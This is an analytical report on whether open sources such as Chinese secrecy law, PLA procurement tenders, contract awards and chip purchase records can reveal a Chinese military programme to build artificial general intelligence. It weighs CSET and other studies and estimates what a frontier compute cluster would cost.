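# Can Open Sources Show Whether China's Military Is Pursuing AGI?

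## The question and what would count as an answer

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, American executives and politicians have often described the United States and China as racing to build it. Many specialists on Chinese AI policy disagree. They conclude that the Chinese government wants AI in factories and public services and has made no visible bid for AGI. Their evidence is published government plans, leaders' speeches and company statements, and hardly any of it comes from the Chinese military.

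Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at the University of Cambridge, made the sceptical case in a June 2025 paper, "The Most Dangerous Fiction". He found little evidence of an AGI effort directed from the top of the Chinese state. He concluded that the story of a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes this line with approval. Ó hÉigeartaigh also acknowledged that he could not see into China's defence sector.

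That caveat is not always repeated. In September 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI" and that there had been "no signs of a major investment in a Manhattan-type Project". The article does not mention the defence sector. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* hints at the limit by saying that China is not obviously trying to beat the United States "at any rate in public". How strongly the lack of signs counts against a military project depends on whether such a project would have left signs where the researchers looked.

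### Terms and institutions

Definitions of AGI vary, and the differences matter in arguments about who is pursuing it. The *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, sets a much higher bar than the definition above. It defines AGI as at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, and adds that AGI would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The Chinese term usually translated as AGI, 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), can also mean merely general-purpose AI.

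Open-source analysis uses only publicly or commercially available information, such as tenders, scientific papers, company records and satellite images. Intelligence agencies also have intercepted messages and human informants, but outsiders see that information only when a government releases it or someone leaks it.

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed force of the Chinese Communist Party. It answers to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. Since a reorganisation in April 2024, the commission has overseen five regional theatre commands, four services and four supporting arms, including a Cyberspace Force and an Information Support Force. Most of the AI policy that foreign analysts read comes from the State Council, China's civilian cabinet. The commission could order a research programme without the State Council publishing anything about it.

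Much of the PLA's research and nearly all of its weapons production happen outside the PLA. A few state-owned defence conglomerates do most of the production. China Electronics Technology Group, for example, makes radars and military electronics, and Norinco makes land weapons. The conglomerates also run their own research institutes and sell civilian goods. The PLA has its own universities, chiefly the National University of Defense Technology. Seven civilian universities, including Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology, have also done weapons research for decades while teaching ordinary students. Western analysts often call these universities the Seven Sons of National Defence.

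Military-civil fusion is China's policy of joining civilian and defence research, industry and procurement. It complicates the question because a civilian laboratory's work can reach the PLA even if no military programme supported it, and a military programme could operate inside an institution that looks civilian.

Intelligentization is the PLA's term for modernising its forces with AI and related technologies. There is plenty of evidence for it. The USCC lists autonomous unmanned systems, data processing, decision-making and "cognitive warfare", meaning attempts to shape what an opponent perceives and believes. None of these requires AGI. Here, a military AGI programme means an effort to achieve AGI that the military directs or funds, so buying AI, even in large amounts, is not enough to count as one.

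### Four possibilities

"Is China racing to AGI?" runs together at least four different situations, and each would leave different evidence.

**One view is that the Chinese state does not aim to build AGI.** Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April 2026, "The goal of Chinese policymakers is not to achieve AGI" (Chan, 2026). He said they want to use AI as a tool. Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* supports this view. It reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's main AI blueprint, does not mention AGI, and that the government has made no concerted move to centralise compute, the processing capacity used to train and run models. The article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it is not an independent second opinion.

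No single document can prove that a government lacks a goal. The case that China's military is not pursuing AGI grows stronger each time leaders set priorities and budgets without an AGI goal in settings where one would naturally appear. Internal guidance showing that leaders had considered AGI and decided not to pursue it would be much stronger evidence than any public plan. One authentic directive that set human-level AI as a target and funded it would disprove the claim.

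**The state openly supports AGI research.** This is the easiest of the four possibilities to confirm, because open support leaves public traces such as grants, institutes and lines in plans. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", as quoted by Transformer, and Beijing has an Institute for General Artificial Intelligence under the scientist Zhu Songchun. *China's Advanced AI Research*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), looked at Chinese work on next-generation AI and did not dismiss AGI as an outcome or treat it as especially likely. But many of these traces use the ambiguous Chinese term, which makes them hard to interpret. Ruling this possibility out would require showing that programmes with that label fund only general-purpose tools. Even a clear case of open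 support might be small, and governments often fund speculative research without racing anyone.

**The military expects to use what commercial laboratories build.** In this case the PLA has no AGI project of its own. It watches the companies, adapts their models and plans to adopt whatever they build next, which is roughly the purpose of military-civil fusion. American legislators already look for such links. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a report on Chinese AI models, with an annex on the AI company Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force and a separate classified annex.

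Contracts and deployments would show that the PLA uses commercial models today, but not that it expects those models to become AGI. Planning documents, or standing agreements that give the military early access to unreleased systems, would be better evidence of that expectation. Proof that the PLA bars commercial models from serious work, or trains its own at the same scale, would be strong evidence against it. Most Chinese laboratories release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so a military unit can adopt one without signing a contract. Procurement records can therefore understate the PLA's use of commercial models.

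**One possibility is that a separate secret military programme exists.** *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) distinguishes "low-AGI", commercial systems for the wider economy, from "high-AGI", systems that a state builds for defence, intelligence and its own survival. The distinction helps specify what to look for, but it is not evidence that anyone has built high-AGI.

An authenticated document would confirm a secret programme. A well-placed insider's account that survived checking would also confirm one, though with less certainty. A large military computing site with no ordinary explanation would suggest one, more strongly if leading researchers had stopped publishing at about the same time. Public sources cannot rule out a small programme, such as thirty people with a modest budget writing papers in a closed institute. A programme that trains frontier models is harder to hide, because it needs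 many chips, a lot of electricity and engineers whose absence others would notice. So anyone who asserts or denies that a secret programme exists should say how big a programme they mean.

Several of these situations can hold at once. Beijing could fund open research while the PLA waits for the companies' products, and a secret programme could run beside both. That programme could also run through a commercial laboratory under classified military direction, which would look like an ordinary supplier from outside. Even if China's leaders had no AGI aim, a PLA institute could have started a small project on its own.

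### Intent, effort and capability

Much of the disagreement comes from treating proof of intent, effort or capability as proof of one of the others. Intent is what people with authority want. Directives and meeting minutes are evidence of it, and speeches are weaker evidence. Effort is the money, staff and machines devoted to the goal. Capability is what an organisation has built or could build with its current resources.

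Chinese companies can clearly intend to build AGI while putting much less effort into it than American ones. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all spoken of pursuing AGI, yet Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in its funding rounds and stock-market listing, by Transformer's count, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. On capability, *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a working paper for the USCC, compares the training of leading models from 2025: about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for the American Grok 4 and 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, a ratio of about 33. This ratio reflects companies' means and doesn't show what Chinese leaders would do with more chips. Luong writes that whether China's emphasis on adoption is a real preference or an adaptation to necessity "is an open question". If it is an adaptation, China could begin an AGI drive when the chip shortage ends.

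Intent can also change quickly. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, argue that research may reach a point where the path to AGI is clear enough that a crash programme could greatly shorten the time needed to get there. If governments believe that point has come, their incentives for openness and cooperation may shift "rather suddenly". A sound finding that Beijing had no such aim in mid-2025 would therefore be weaker evidence of its aims at the end of 2026. It would be weakest for the military, because a change of intent there would be the least likely to become visible.

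### The commission's Manhattan Project

The answer can affect US policy. The first recommendation in the USCC's report of 19 November 2024 was that Congress create and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to get to AGI first. Under this recommendation, Congress would give the executive branch authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the secretary of defense would give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority for defence orders. All twelve commissioners voted to approve the report.

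The evidence it offered about China was thinner. The USCC's key findings describe rapid advances, "noteworthy investments" and many "government-led and ostensibly private efforts to develop advanced AI models". They also describe China's record across the main parts of AI competition as mixed, with the United States ahead in advanced chips, total compute and AI models. These findings are evidence of a capable rival with military uses for AI, but none of them concerns a Chinese plan to build AGI. Commissioner Jacob Helberg went further on the day of publication, telling Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024).

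The journalist Garrison Lovely replied the same day, in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, that the commission was calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence". Lovely found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the 793-page report, all in the passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Lovely also listed errors, including references to a "ChatGPT-3" that never existed and a description of OpenAI, a company, as "a closed model", and compared the affair to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead in missiles that turned out not to exist. The lack of evidence is the serious charge, because the errors suggest careless drafting and have no bearing on what China is doing. Lovely did not rule out that China was rushing to build AGI.

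Helberg did not answer Lovely's request for comment. The nearest thing to a defence came in February 2025, when two of the commissioners spoke to Axios (2025). Michael Kuiken recalled telling colleagues that "we should assume that at any time we are going to be surprised" by how advanced China is, and that they should not count on the intelligence community to announce it. Randall Schriver worried more about complacency while China moved rapidly ahead.

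This is an argument for insurance, and it has some force, since a well-hidden programme would come to light late. But it gives no reason to think that such a programme is likely, and it would justify the same crash effort whatever China was doing. That effort might also provoke the programme it is meant to guard against. In a comment that Lovely appended to the article, the writer Gwern asked what the United States would do after winning a race that only it was running, once its success had persuaded Beijing to start. Gwern also passed on the impressions of Steve Hsu, a longtime China hawk, who had talked to investors, officials and researchers in Shanghai and Beijing and come away convinced that there was no Chinese Manhattan Project. Such conversations are decent evidence about the mood of the technology world, but people in it would not necessarily know about a closed military effort.

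The commissioners may have known more than they printed. They received classified briefings, and the USCC says it puts some of what it learns into a classified annex. The briefing topics it lists include Chinese overhead surveillance and Taiwan's priorities but not AI, though these are only examples. Outsiders cannot check whether the commissioners had unpublished evidence, and there is some reason not to take it on trust that they did. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", according to a New Yorker account that Transformer cites. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

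The commission's emphasis has since moved. Its top recommendation in 2025 was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. By August 2026 Kuiken was calling a national data strategy "our most important recommendation", according to *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), the Shanghai news site 观察者网's hostile account of a Reuters report. The same article reports that the commission visited China that July for the first time in seven years, and that Kuiken complained the delegation could not get many of the meetings it sought. Denis Simon, an analyst of Chinese technology, explained that Beijing sees risk and little gain in letting executives of its leading technology companies talk candidly to the commissioners.

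## How China keeps defence research and purchasing out of view

Foreigners who cannot get candid meetings in China can still read documents, but Chinese officials and officers choose which documents about the military reach the public. They work under the Law on Guarding State Secrets, which China's legislature revised in February 2024, effective 1 May. The law covers secrets in defence, foreign affairs, the economy and science, among other fields, and classifies them as top secret, highly secret or secret.

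The Central Military Commission decides which military matters count as secret and writes the armed forces' secrecy rules. The law requires publication of lists of secret matters only "within the relevant scope", so outsiders may be unable to check whether the military list includes research on human-level AI.

Under classification rules in force since May 2025, an office that carries out a secret decision classifies the resulting papers on the basis of that decision. If the commission secretly ordered an AGI programme, the plans, budgets and contracts that followed would normally be secret too. But a small experiment that a PLA college started on its own might not be secret. Public records therefore over-represent minor projects.

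Chinese law sets some limits on secrecy. The State Council's (2024) regulations implementing the secrecy law forbid offices to classify anything they are legally required to publish. Offices must also review their secrets every year. But by default, information can stay classified for up to 30 years if it is top secret, 20 if highly secret and 10 if secret, and an office can extend these terms. A top-secret project approved this year could stay classified until 2056 without an extension, and the law would not require anyone to publish its records after that.

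### Approval, budget and research plan

Suppose a PLA institute decides to build a large AI model for planning military operations. It commissions research from a civilian university and buys servers, software and testing from companies.

Beijing publishes a yearly total for defence spending and has at times divided it into personnel, training and equipment, but a single research project is far too small to stand out in these figures. The institute and the university keep the project's detailed budget in their files.

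Tsinghua University's rules for archiving defence research (2025) list the documents a project produces before work starts: the funder's project guide, a feasibility study, budget papers, the application, the reviews, the approval and a task contract. The research plan follows. Companion rules require the university to keep original contracts, acceptance certificates, funding tables and a list of each year's defence projects. So a full paper trail exists at one of China's best-known civilian universities. A leaker could expose it, but the public has no general right to read it.

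Our project also needs a secrecy level. Nanchang Hangkong University, an aviation university, explained in 2015 how it assigns one. The university keeps any level the funder has already set. Otherwise, the project normally stays unclassified unless a university committee finds that it involves state secrets. A lower category, "internal control", covers projects that might involve secrets but have no level, or that touch the university's own interests. Staff handle these much like classified projects and may not use internet-connected computers to work on the core content.

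The 2024 law has a similar national category called "work secrets", for matters that are not state secrets but would do some harm if they leaked. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that the category applies mainly to government staff. Even so, a missing document may not be a classified one, and our planning model could disappear from public sources before anyone classified it.

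### Tenders, licences and contracts

Ministry of Finance rules in force since March 2020 require China's civilian agencies to publish information about their purchases, including tenders, single-supplier notices, award results and contracts. But the Government Procurement Law exempts purchases that involve state secrets and leaves military purchasing to the Central Military Commission. The PLA runs its own procurement websites.

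In practice, military purchases fall into three groups according to who can read about them. Anyone can read public notices. Registered or vetted suppliers can read restricted material, which often includes the detailed documents behind a public notice. Only firms with a security licence can read classified requirements, and several Chinese cities have opened offices where these firms consult them in person instead of online.

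The restricted layer covers even ordinary purchases. In January 2025 the PLA's National University of Defense Technology told bidders on one project to obtain the tender documents electronically through the military procurement website. Bidders needed a digital certificate, which took at least two working days to approve, and their representatives had to prove that the bidding firm had paid the representatives' social insurance for three consecutive months. A foreign researcher could not easily pass as a bidder. That July the university published its requirements for another contract, which included upgrades to its graduate admissions system, but withheld its coding standards until the winner had signed a confidentiality agreement. A buyer that is this secretive about admissions software will be secretive about a military planning model too, so the secrecy is weak evidence that the model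 is important.

Buyers can also advertise a purchase openly without stating its purpose. In June 2025 Shanghai Changzheng Hospital, a military hospital, offered up to 180,000 yuan (about $25,000) for tests of "a certain software system". In an undated tender, Xi'an Jiaotong University, a civilian institution, offered up to 1.4 million yuan for 60 days' use of an urban area at least five kilometres deep, with a street network and at least three usable buildings. It described the purpose only as "specific test tasks" and required bidders to hold a weapons-research security licence of level two or higher. The tests may have been for drones or ground robots, but the tender gives too little detail to confirm this.

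Article 41 of the secrets law requires companies and institutes to pass a review and obtain a security licence before they research or make weapons or build classified computer systems. Private firms have also needed other permits, depending on how sensitive the contract was, according to *Opinions on Measures to Accelerate the Absorption of Leading Private Enterprises*, a 2014 Chinese document translated by CSET. Holders of the top-level security licence work on the most sensitive equipment. CISTEC, a Japanese centre for export-control information, gives the example of Capital Aerospace Machinery, which made the DF-4 intercontinental missile. If a leading AI laboratory obtained a top-level licence, it would show that the laboratory could take secret work, but that work might be anything from translation software to an AGI project.

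Some contracts never go through a public competition. A firm that does well on a public contract can gain access to nonpublic ones, which the PLA offers by invitation or to a single supplier, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a CSET study of published contract awards. In our example, the institute might advertise a contract for a cheap prototype, pick the best firm and then commission the full system without publishing a notice. The public record would contain only the prototype contract, and an analyst could easily conclude that the PLA had dropped the project.

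### Staff, papers, patents and delivery

The people on the project come under secrecy rules as well. Nanchang Hangkong University's staff rules from 2018 require vetting before anyone starts classified work. The university checks nationality, politics, career, social ties and foreign contacts, and turns away anyone with permanent residence abroad. Under the national law, staff in classified posts need approval to leave the country, and they face limits on travel and new jobs for a period after they leave the post. Graduate students can also take part. National rules from 2016 provide for classified theses, though they normally restrict students to the lowest level of secrets. A scientist who stops travelling may therefore be doing classified work, but that doesn't show whether the work is on AI or on another subject, such as sonar.

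Institutions have to check papers for secrets before publication, and inventors can file defence patents through a separate confidential system. A good deal still becomes public, including information that could embarrass the PLA. Reuters (2025) found that the PLA Rocket Force University of Engineering had filed a patent as recently as June 2025 for a system that detects targets in remote-sensing images. The university said that it had trained the model on Nvidia A100 chips, which the United States has barred from export to China since 2022.

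Outsiders can see little of the delivery, because the university files an acceptance certificate and the model goes to a military site. The State Council and the Central Military Commission have tightened protection of such places with joint regulations that took effect on 15 September 2025, according to Global Times' *China unveils regulations on protecting military industrial facilities* (2025). The regulations cover buildings and sites for researching, making, testing and storing important weapons, according to CGTN's *Xi Jinping signs order on protection of military-industrial facilities* (2025). It is unclear whether a data centre that trains military AI would count.

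By the end, our project might have left a prototype tender, a patent and a few job advertisements in public. Open-source analysts work by combining such records. Article 36 of the 2024 law addresses this risk. It requires secrecy agencies to set up controls against leaks that arise when someone combines data, and it makes state bodies and other organisations that handle secrets responsible for protecting any combined data that amounts to a state secret.

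### Narrower access for foreigners

Foreign researchers have also lost access to material that Chinese readers can still use. After China's Data Security Law took effect in September 2021, Chinese data suppliers became more careful with foreign customers. In March 2023 CNKI, the main Chinese database of academic work, told foreign libraries that it would suspend access to several collections, including dissertations and conference papers, from 1 April. That spring, The Wall Street Journal reported that Wind, a financial data company, had cut some overseas clients off from company records. In May 2023 the Journal reported that American think-tank studies based on Chinese open sources had helped prompt the restrictions.

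The revised counter-espionage law, in force since 1 July 2023, raised the personal risk of sharing information. It extended the definition of espionage beyond state secrets and intelligence to include obtaining or illegally providing other documents and data that bear on national security and interests. That wording is vague enough to worry a Chinese consultant who answers a foreign client's questions about a defence supplier. Two months before the law took effect, state television accused Capvision, which connects clients with industry experts, of helping foreigners obtain sensitive information. Hong Kong, long a convenient base for research on mainland companies, passed its own security ordinance in March 2024. Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* (2024) advises companies doing due diligence there to change their procedures.

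In March 2024 China's internet regulator loosened the rules somewhat by exempting data from academic cooperation and trade from export review, as long as it contained no personal information or "important data". The exemption removed one legal obstacle but did not require CNKI or Wind to restore access, and it is unclear how much foreign subscribers can read in late 2026.

Military tenders stayed at least partly open for longer. Reuters reported that Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, analysed several hundred tenders from the PLA's procurement network over six months of 2025. But in February 2026, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul wrote in *China's Military AI Wish List*, another CSET study, that the tenders they had collected from 2023 and 2024 were "no longer accessible online".

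### Material withheld, removed or published for effect

The PLA does not publish all its records, so analysts have to estimate how much of a programme would normally become public before they draw conclusions from a lack of evidence. Very little normally becomes public about large weapons programmes. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems among more than 9,000 AI-related tenders, although the PLA certainly buys such systems. A big AGI programme could be absent from the tenders for the same reason.

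Removed material is easier to recover, because someone may have saved a copy. Probasco and colleagues worked from their own collection. They did not cite individual tenders, partly because the originals were gone and partly because the contents were sensitive, so readers have to trust their quotations. Removal also does not prove that a document mattered. Agencies routinely delete old notices, while website operators must delete leaked secrets when the authorities order it, and outsiders cannot tell which has happened. Some Chinese official websites refuse connections from abroad, so a page that seems to have been removed may still be available inside China.

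Companies and researchers also publish material meant to impress. In February 2025 the arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that runs on DeepSeek's AI and can carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres per hour. Party officials promoted it as an early sign of China catching up with the United States. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University wrote that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and said human planners would need 48 hours. Reuters could not verify that claim, or establish whether all the products in the documents it reviewed had been built. Companies want customers and academics want grants, so both have reasons to exaggerate even if they have no plan to fool foreigners.

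Deliberate deception is harder to assess. A government could fill its public plans with factories and hospitals while it pursued AGI in secret. It would not need to fake those plans, which could be sincere but incomplete. Fake plans would also mislead the Chinese officials and companies that act on them. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA was so explicit in its tenders because it wanted bids from commercial firms outside the traditional defence industry, and it had to tell those firms what it needed. A false tender would waste the time of the suppliers it was trying to attract. The published tenders are therefore fairly trustworthy evidence of what the PLA wanted to buy, but a much less reliable guide to everything it wanted.

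### American secrecy as a comparison

The United States also hides much of its military research. It too has three levels of classification, and contractors need security clearances for secret work. Federal agencies can skip the usual public notice of a contract if it would reveal secret information. Some "special access programmes" restrict information even among people with top-secret clearance. The government created these arrangements for nuclear weapons, aircraft and spying, long before it became concerned about AGI.

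The secrecy of Chinese military AI is weak evidence of an AGI aim, because the PLA would classify targeting software and submarine sensors whether or not it also had an AGI project. A change in what is kept secret could be stronger evidence. If several military institutes stopped publishing on general-purpose reasoning models but kept publishing on drones and image recognition, someone would have singled out reasoning models for secrecy.

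In China, a lack of public evidence is also a weaker sign that no programme exists than it would be in the United States. Secret American programmes need funding from Congress, and they face auditors, lawsuits and reporters who can publish leaks. Few Chinese institutions outside the Party and the military could force disclosure of a PLA programme.

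## What military tenders and contract awards reveal

Even so, the PLA has published hundreds of thousands of purchasing notices since 2020, and they are probably the most detailed open record of what it wants from AI. CSET researchers have worked with such records since at least October 2021, when Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy published "Harnessed Lightning", a study of how the Chinese military was adopting AI. For the two later CSET studies, McFaul and colleagues used award notices, which name the winner of a contract and often give the price. Probasco and colleagues used tenders, which come earlier and describe what the buyer wants. Both studies cover 2023 and 2024, so they end just before DeepSeek became famous for its R1 model in January 2025.

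### From notice to dataset

The two studies used nearly the same method. The researchers sorted a large collection of Chinese military procurement documents by type. The award study covers winning-bid and single-supplier announcements, and the tender study covers open tenders, requests for quotations and statements that a unit intended to buy something. One purchase may therefore appear more than once among the tenders, so the gap between more than 9,000 tenders and 2,857 awards does not mean that two-thirds of the projects failed.

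Next they searched for Chinese keywords, from "neural network" and "swarm" to "finger vein recognition". The list includes "strong AI" and "general intelligence" but not the usual term for AGI, 通用人工智能. However, that term contains 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence"), which is on the list, so a notice seeking AGI by name would have passed this first filter. Neither study reports such a notice. This is some evidence that the PLA does not advertise for AGI, though McFaul and colleagues do not say whether "strong AI" or "general intelligence" matched anything, and Probasco and colleagues read only part of their collection by hand.

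The researchers then checked the remaining notices in two ways. They compared each project title with a second pair of keyword lists. "Server", "GPU" and "model" counted as evidence that a project involved AI, while "hospital", "canteen", "equipment" and "construction" counted against this. Separately, they had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, a small language model, judge each notice against a written definition. The researchers accepted the result when both checks agreed. Otherwise, a person read the notice and decided.

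This is a sensible way to handle thousands of documents, but it could miss evidence relevant to AGI. A contract to build a computing centre would very likely have "construction" in its title. If the language model also judged the contract to be ordinary building work, nobody would have read it.

The definition is broad, covering anything that may involve AI software, hardware that may run it, or the collection and labelling of data, and excluding only medical systems. A narrower rule gives a much smaller count. Datenna, a company that sells data on China, flagged 1,617 tenders in *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) by searching for two Chinese words meaning "smart" or "intelligent".

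The total number of PLA procurement notices is uncertain. Datenna holds about 850,000 PLA procurement records from 2020 to mid-2025, or roughly 400 a day. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* puts the number of notices on the PLA's procurement platform at around 25,000 a day. The two organisations may be counting different things, but until someone explains the gap, no one can say what share of PLA purchasing goes to AI.

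The researchers used the language model to extract details such as the price, the winner and the losing bidders from the notices they kept, and to translate the tenders into English. They checked a sample by hand, and Probasco and colleagues went back to the Chinese text of the tenders they analysed, but neither study reports an error rate.

The award study's last step was to trace winners to their parent companies. McFaul and colleagues found 439 organisations with at least two awards, and 338 remained after they credited subsidiaries' contracts to the parents. They relied mainly on what companies say about themselves, which can mislead. iFlytek Digital won 20 contracts, more than any other company in the study without declared state ownership. The speech-recognition company iFlytek reportedly sold its stake in iFlytek Digital in 2021, but the new owners were iFlytek executives.

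Buyers can also be hard to identify. The Wire China notes that some official procurement data conceals the buyer's name, which generally indicates that the buyer is a sensitive state organisation.

### What the PLA asked for

Probasco and colleagues concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance and targeting. Most of the requests they describe are for tools for specific tasks. PLA units wanted software to pick out submarines from sonar data, calculate satellite orbits, clean up weak sensor signals and translate Ukrainian documents. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another asked for a deepfake system with a library of video, audio and text in at least ten languages, so that operators could swap faces and generate false scenes. A request for base security listed over 1,000 cameras, over 250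 drones and more than 130 pairs of translation glasses.

A few requests were broader. Some units wanted systems to collect news, social media and business data from around the world and forecast unrest or political tension. One tender called for "general and domain-specific intelligent models" and "large foundation models" that would work together on video, images, speech, text and code. This request comes closer to AGI than any other in the study, but still not very close. "General" here most naturally describes models that can handle many subjects rather than a single field. The buyer wanted to connect models into a working system, and nothing in the quoted text suggests that it wanted to invent a new kind of intelligence.

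The schedules fit that reading. Many tenders gave the winner three to six months to deliver, and most had fairly small budgets. Probasco and colleagues infer that the PLA is testing many prototypes and does not expect all of them to work. CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), an article by the three researchers for Foreign Affairs, goes further and describes a military "not waiting for AI breakthroughs" (quoted in Hvylya) and betting on incremental gains.

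The tenders suggest a preference for quick results, but this may not hold for the PLA as a whole. Public tenders suit small, quick jobs, so an analyst who reads only tenders will see that preference whatever else the PLA is doing.

The study also left out most requests for semiconductors, satellites, robots and autonomous vehicles, which CSET plans to cover separately. The semiconductor requests matter most to the question of AGI, because a military that wanted to train very large models would have to buy or rent many chips.

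### How large the contracts are

Analysts can use prices in the award notices to check whether these contracts could fund an AGI programme. McFaul and colleagues found prices in 2,090 of their 2,857 notices. These awards totalled $535.5 million, a mean of about $256,000 each. The study does not give a median, but most of the priced contracts were for relatively small sums, so the typical award was probably smaller than the mean.

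The mean also varies by type of supplier. Among organisations with at least two awards, state-owned companies averaged $747,340 per priced contract, companies that reported no state ownership $170,048, and universities and research institutes $161,438. Some projects were well above the average for their type of supplier. An institute of China Electronics Technology Group won $5.1 million for an information system based on big data, and Northwestern Polytechnical University won almost $700,000 for "the Design and Verification of a Certain Model Algorithm". Outsiders can learn almost nothing about the university's project from its title.

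A frontier AI system costs far more than any of these. Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo said the networks that run advanced AI usually have 100,000 chips or more (The New York Times, *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says*, 2026). Rizzo had a reason to pick a large number because he was playing down the PLA's interest in Nvidia, but clusters of that size do exist.

WireScreen, a corporate data company, examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. The largest contract described in its press release, *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), was worth 395.99 million yuan (about $55 million). The PLA's National University of Defense Technology awarded it to the distributor Digital China for a cluster of 474 linked servers, at about $116,000 per server.

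AI servers commonly hold eight chips each. If these did too, a cluster of 100,000 chips would need 12,500 servers and cost about $1.45 billion at the same price per server. This rough estimate is probably low because it leaves out the building, electricity and staff. Newer chips or fewer chips per server would also raise the cost.

Still, $1.45 billion is 2.7 times the total value of the priced awards in the CSET study, and those awards also covered drones, simulators and translation software. The average award would buy two nodes, so a programme that bought its hardware through average-sized contracts would need about 5,700 of them, roughly twice as many as McFaul and colleagues found for all purposes over two years.

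If each of the 767 notices without prices was worth as much as the average award to a state-owned company, together they would add about $573 million, and the total for all military AI in the study would still be less than the cost of one such cluster. But the published data don't rule out that the unpriced contracts were worth much more.

The $55 million contract shows that the PLA sometimes makes large computing purchases openly, even for a university that has been under American trade restrictions since 2015. Part of a large AGI programme could therefore appear in a public notice. But the university could use such a cluster for weapons simulation, weather forecasting or language models, and an analyst could not tell which from the price and the number of nodes.

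A small programme would also be hard to recognise, because thirty researchers could start with a few ordinary servers, and that purchase would look like hundreds of others. Since the award notices could not show an AGI programme of either size, not finding one in them is very weak evidence that none exists.

### DeepSeek and Nvidia in the notices

The most widely reported notices name a Chinese AI model or an American chip. The Jamestown Foundation found dozens of PLA procurement documents over six months of 2025 that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. According to The Jerusalem Post's published version of its investigation, Reuters saw a dozen such tenders from that year and only one that named Qwen, Alibaba's competing model. Reuters could not verify every tender that Jamestown had counted.

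McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* gives the best picture of what the buyers wanted. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui Province requested a cyber range, a practice network for attack and defence, that would work with DeepSeek and other large models and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". In August, another unit requested a DeepSeek system for translation, document writing, flight-path analysis and image comparison. Other requests covered the control of groups of unmanned vehicles, "psychological attack" and propaganda.

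These tenders are good evidence that parts of the PLA think commercial language models are worth trying. They are weaker evidence that the models work in the field, because a tender comes before the product and may never lead to one. They also show little about DeepSeek's role, since contractors can build on its open-weight models without its help. Jamestown found that private firms won most of the contracts for such tools.

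Buying a commercial model also does not imply that the military is pursuing AGI. If anything, the tenders suggest that ordinary units have no better military model. McFaul and Bresnick write that, to their knowledge, China's most capable models are being developed by commercial laboratories, not the government. The tenders don't rule out a better model in a secret programme, which would have little reason to share it with users such as a cyber range in Anhui.

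The chip notices are more numerous. WireScreen counted more than 540 records that name particular AI chips. Nvidia's A100 appears in 177 of them and the more powerful H100 in 58, and such records kept appearing after Washington restricted the sale of these chips to China. Nearly every branch of the PLA sought Nvidia chips, and the Cyberspace Force bought more American AI technology than any other branch, according to The New York Times.

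Most of the requests with known quantities were small. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors, using DeepSeek and Qwen models much smaller than the largest in each family. In January 2024 a Cyberspace Force unit asked for four servers with A100s and required that they run hashcat, a program for cracking passwords. Other buyers worked on war games and simulations of nuclear explosions, and none of these uses needs AGI.

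Some units rented computing power instead of buying it. WireScreen describes a 20-million-yuan agreement (about $2.8 million) that let the PLA's logistics force use chips in a commercial data centre. In July 2024 another unit sought 10 million core hours (a measure of processor time) on a supercomputer, from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia chips. A notice for rented computing may give the hours and price but not the program the unit will run.

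The New York Times notes that the chip records document suppliers' agreements to deliver, but not the deliveries themselves. After the export controls of 2022 and 2023, the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which belongs to the Cyberspace Force, failed to complete some purchases and had to advertise them again in another form. Adding up the chips in these notices could therefore count the same demand twice.

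The people who publish these findings also have their own aims. McFaul and Bresnick, writing in April 2026 as a House committee prepared to discuss bills on chip exports, argued for tighter limits. WireScreen sells access to its data. These interests may affect which examples they choose, but give little reason to doubt that the notices exist, since several organisations found similar ones. McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot judge from the documents how widely the PLA uses American chips.

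### What the method can show

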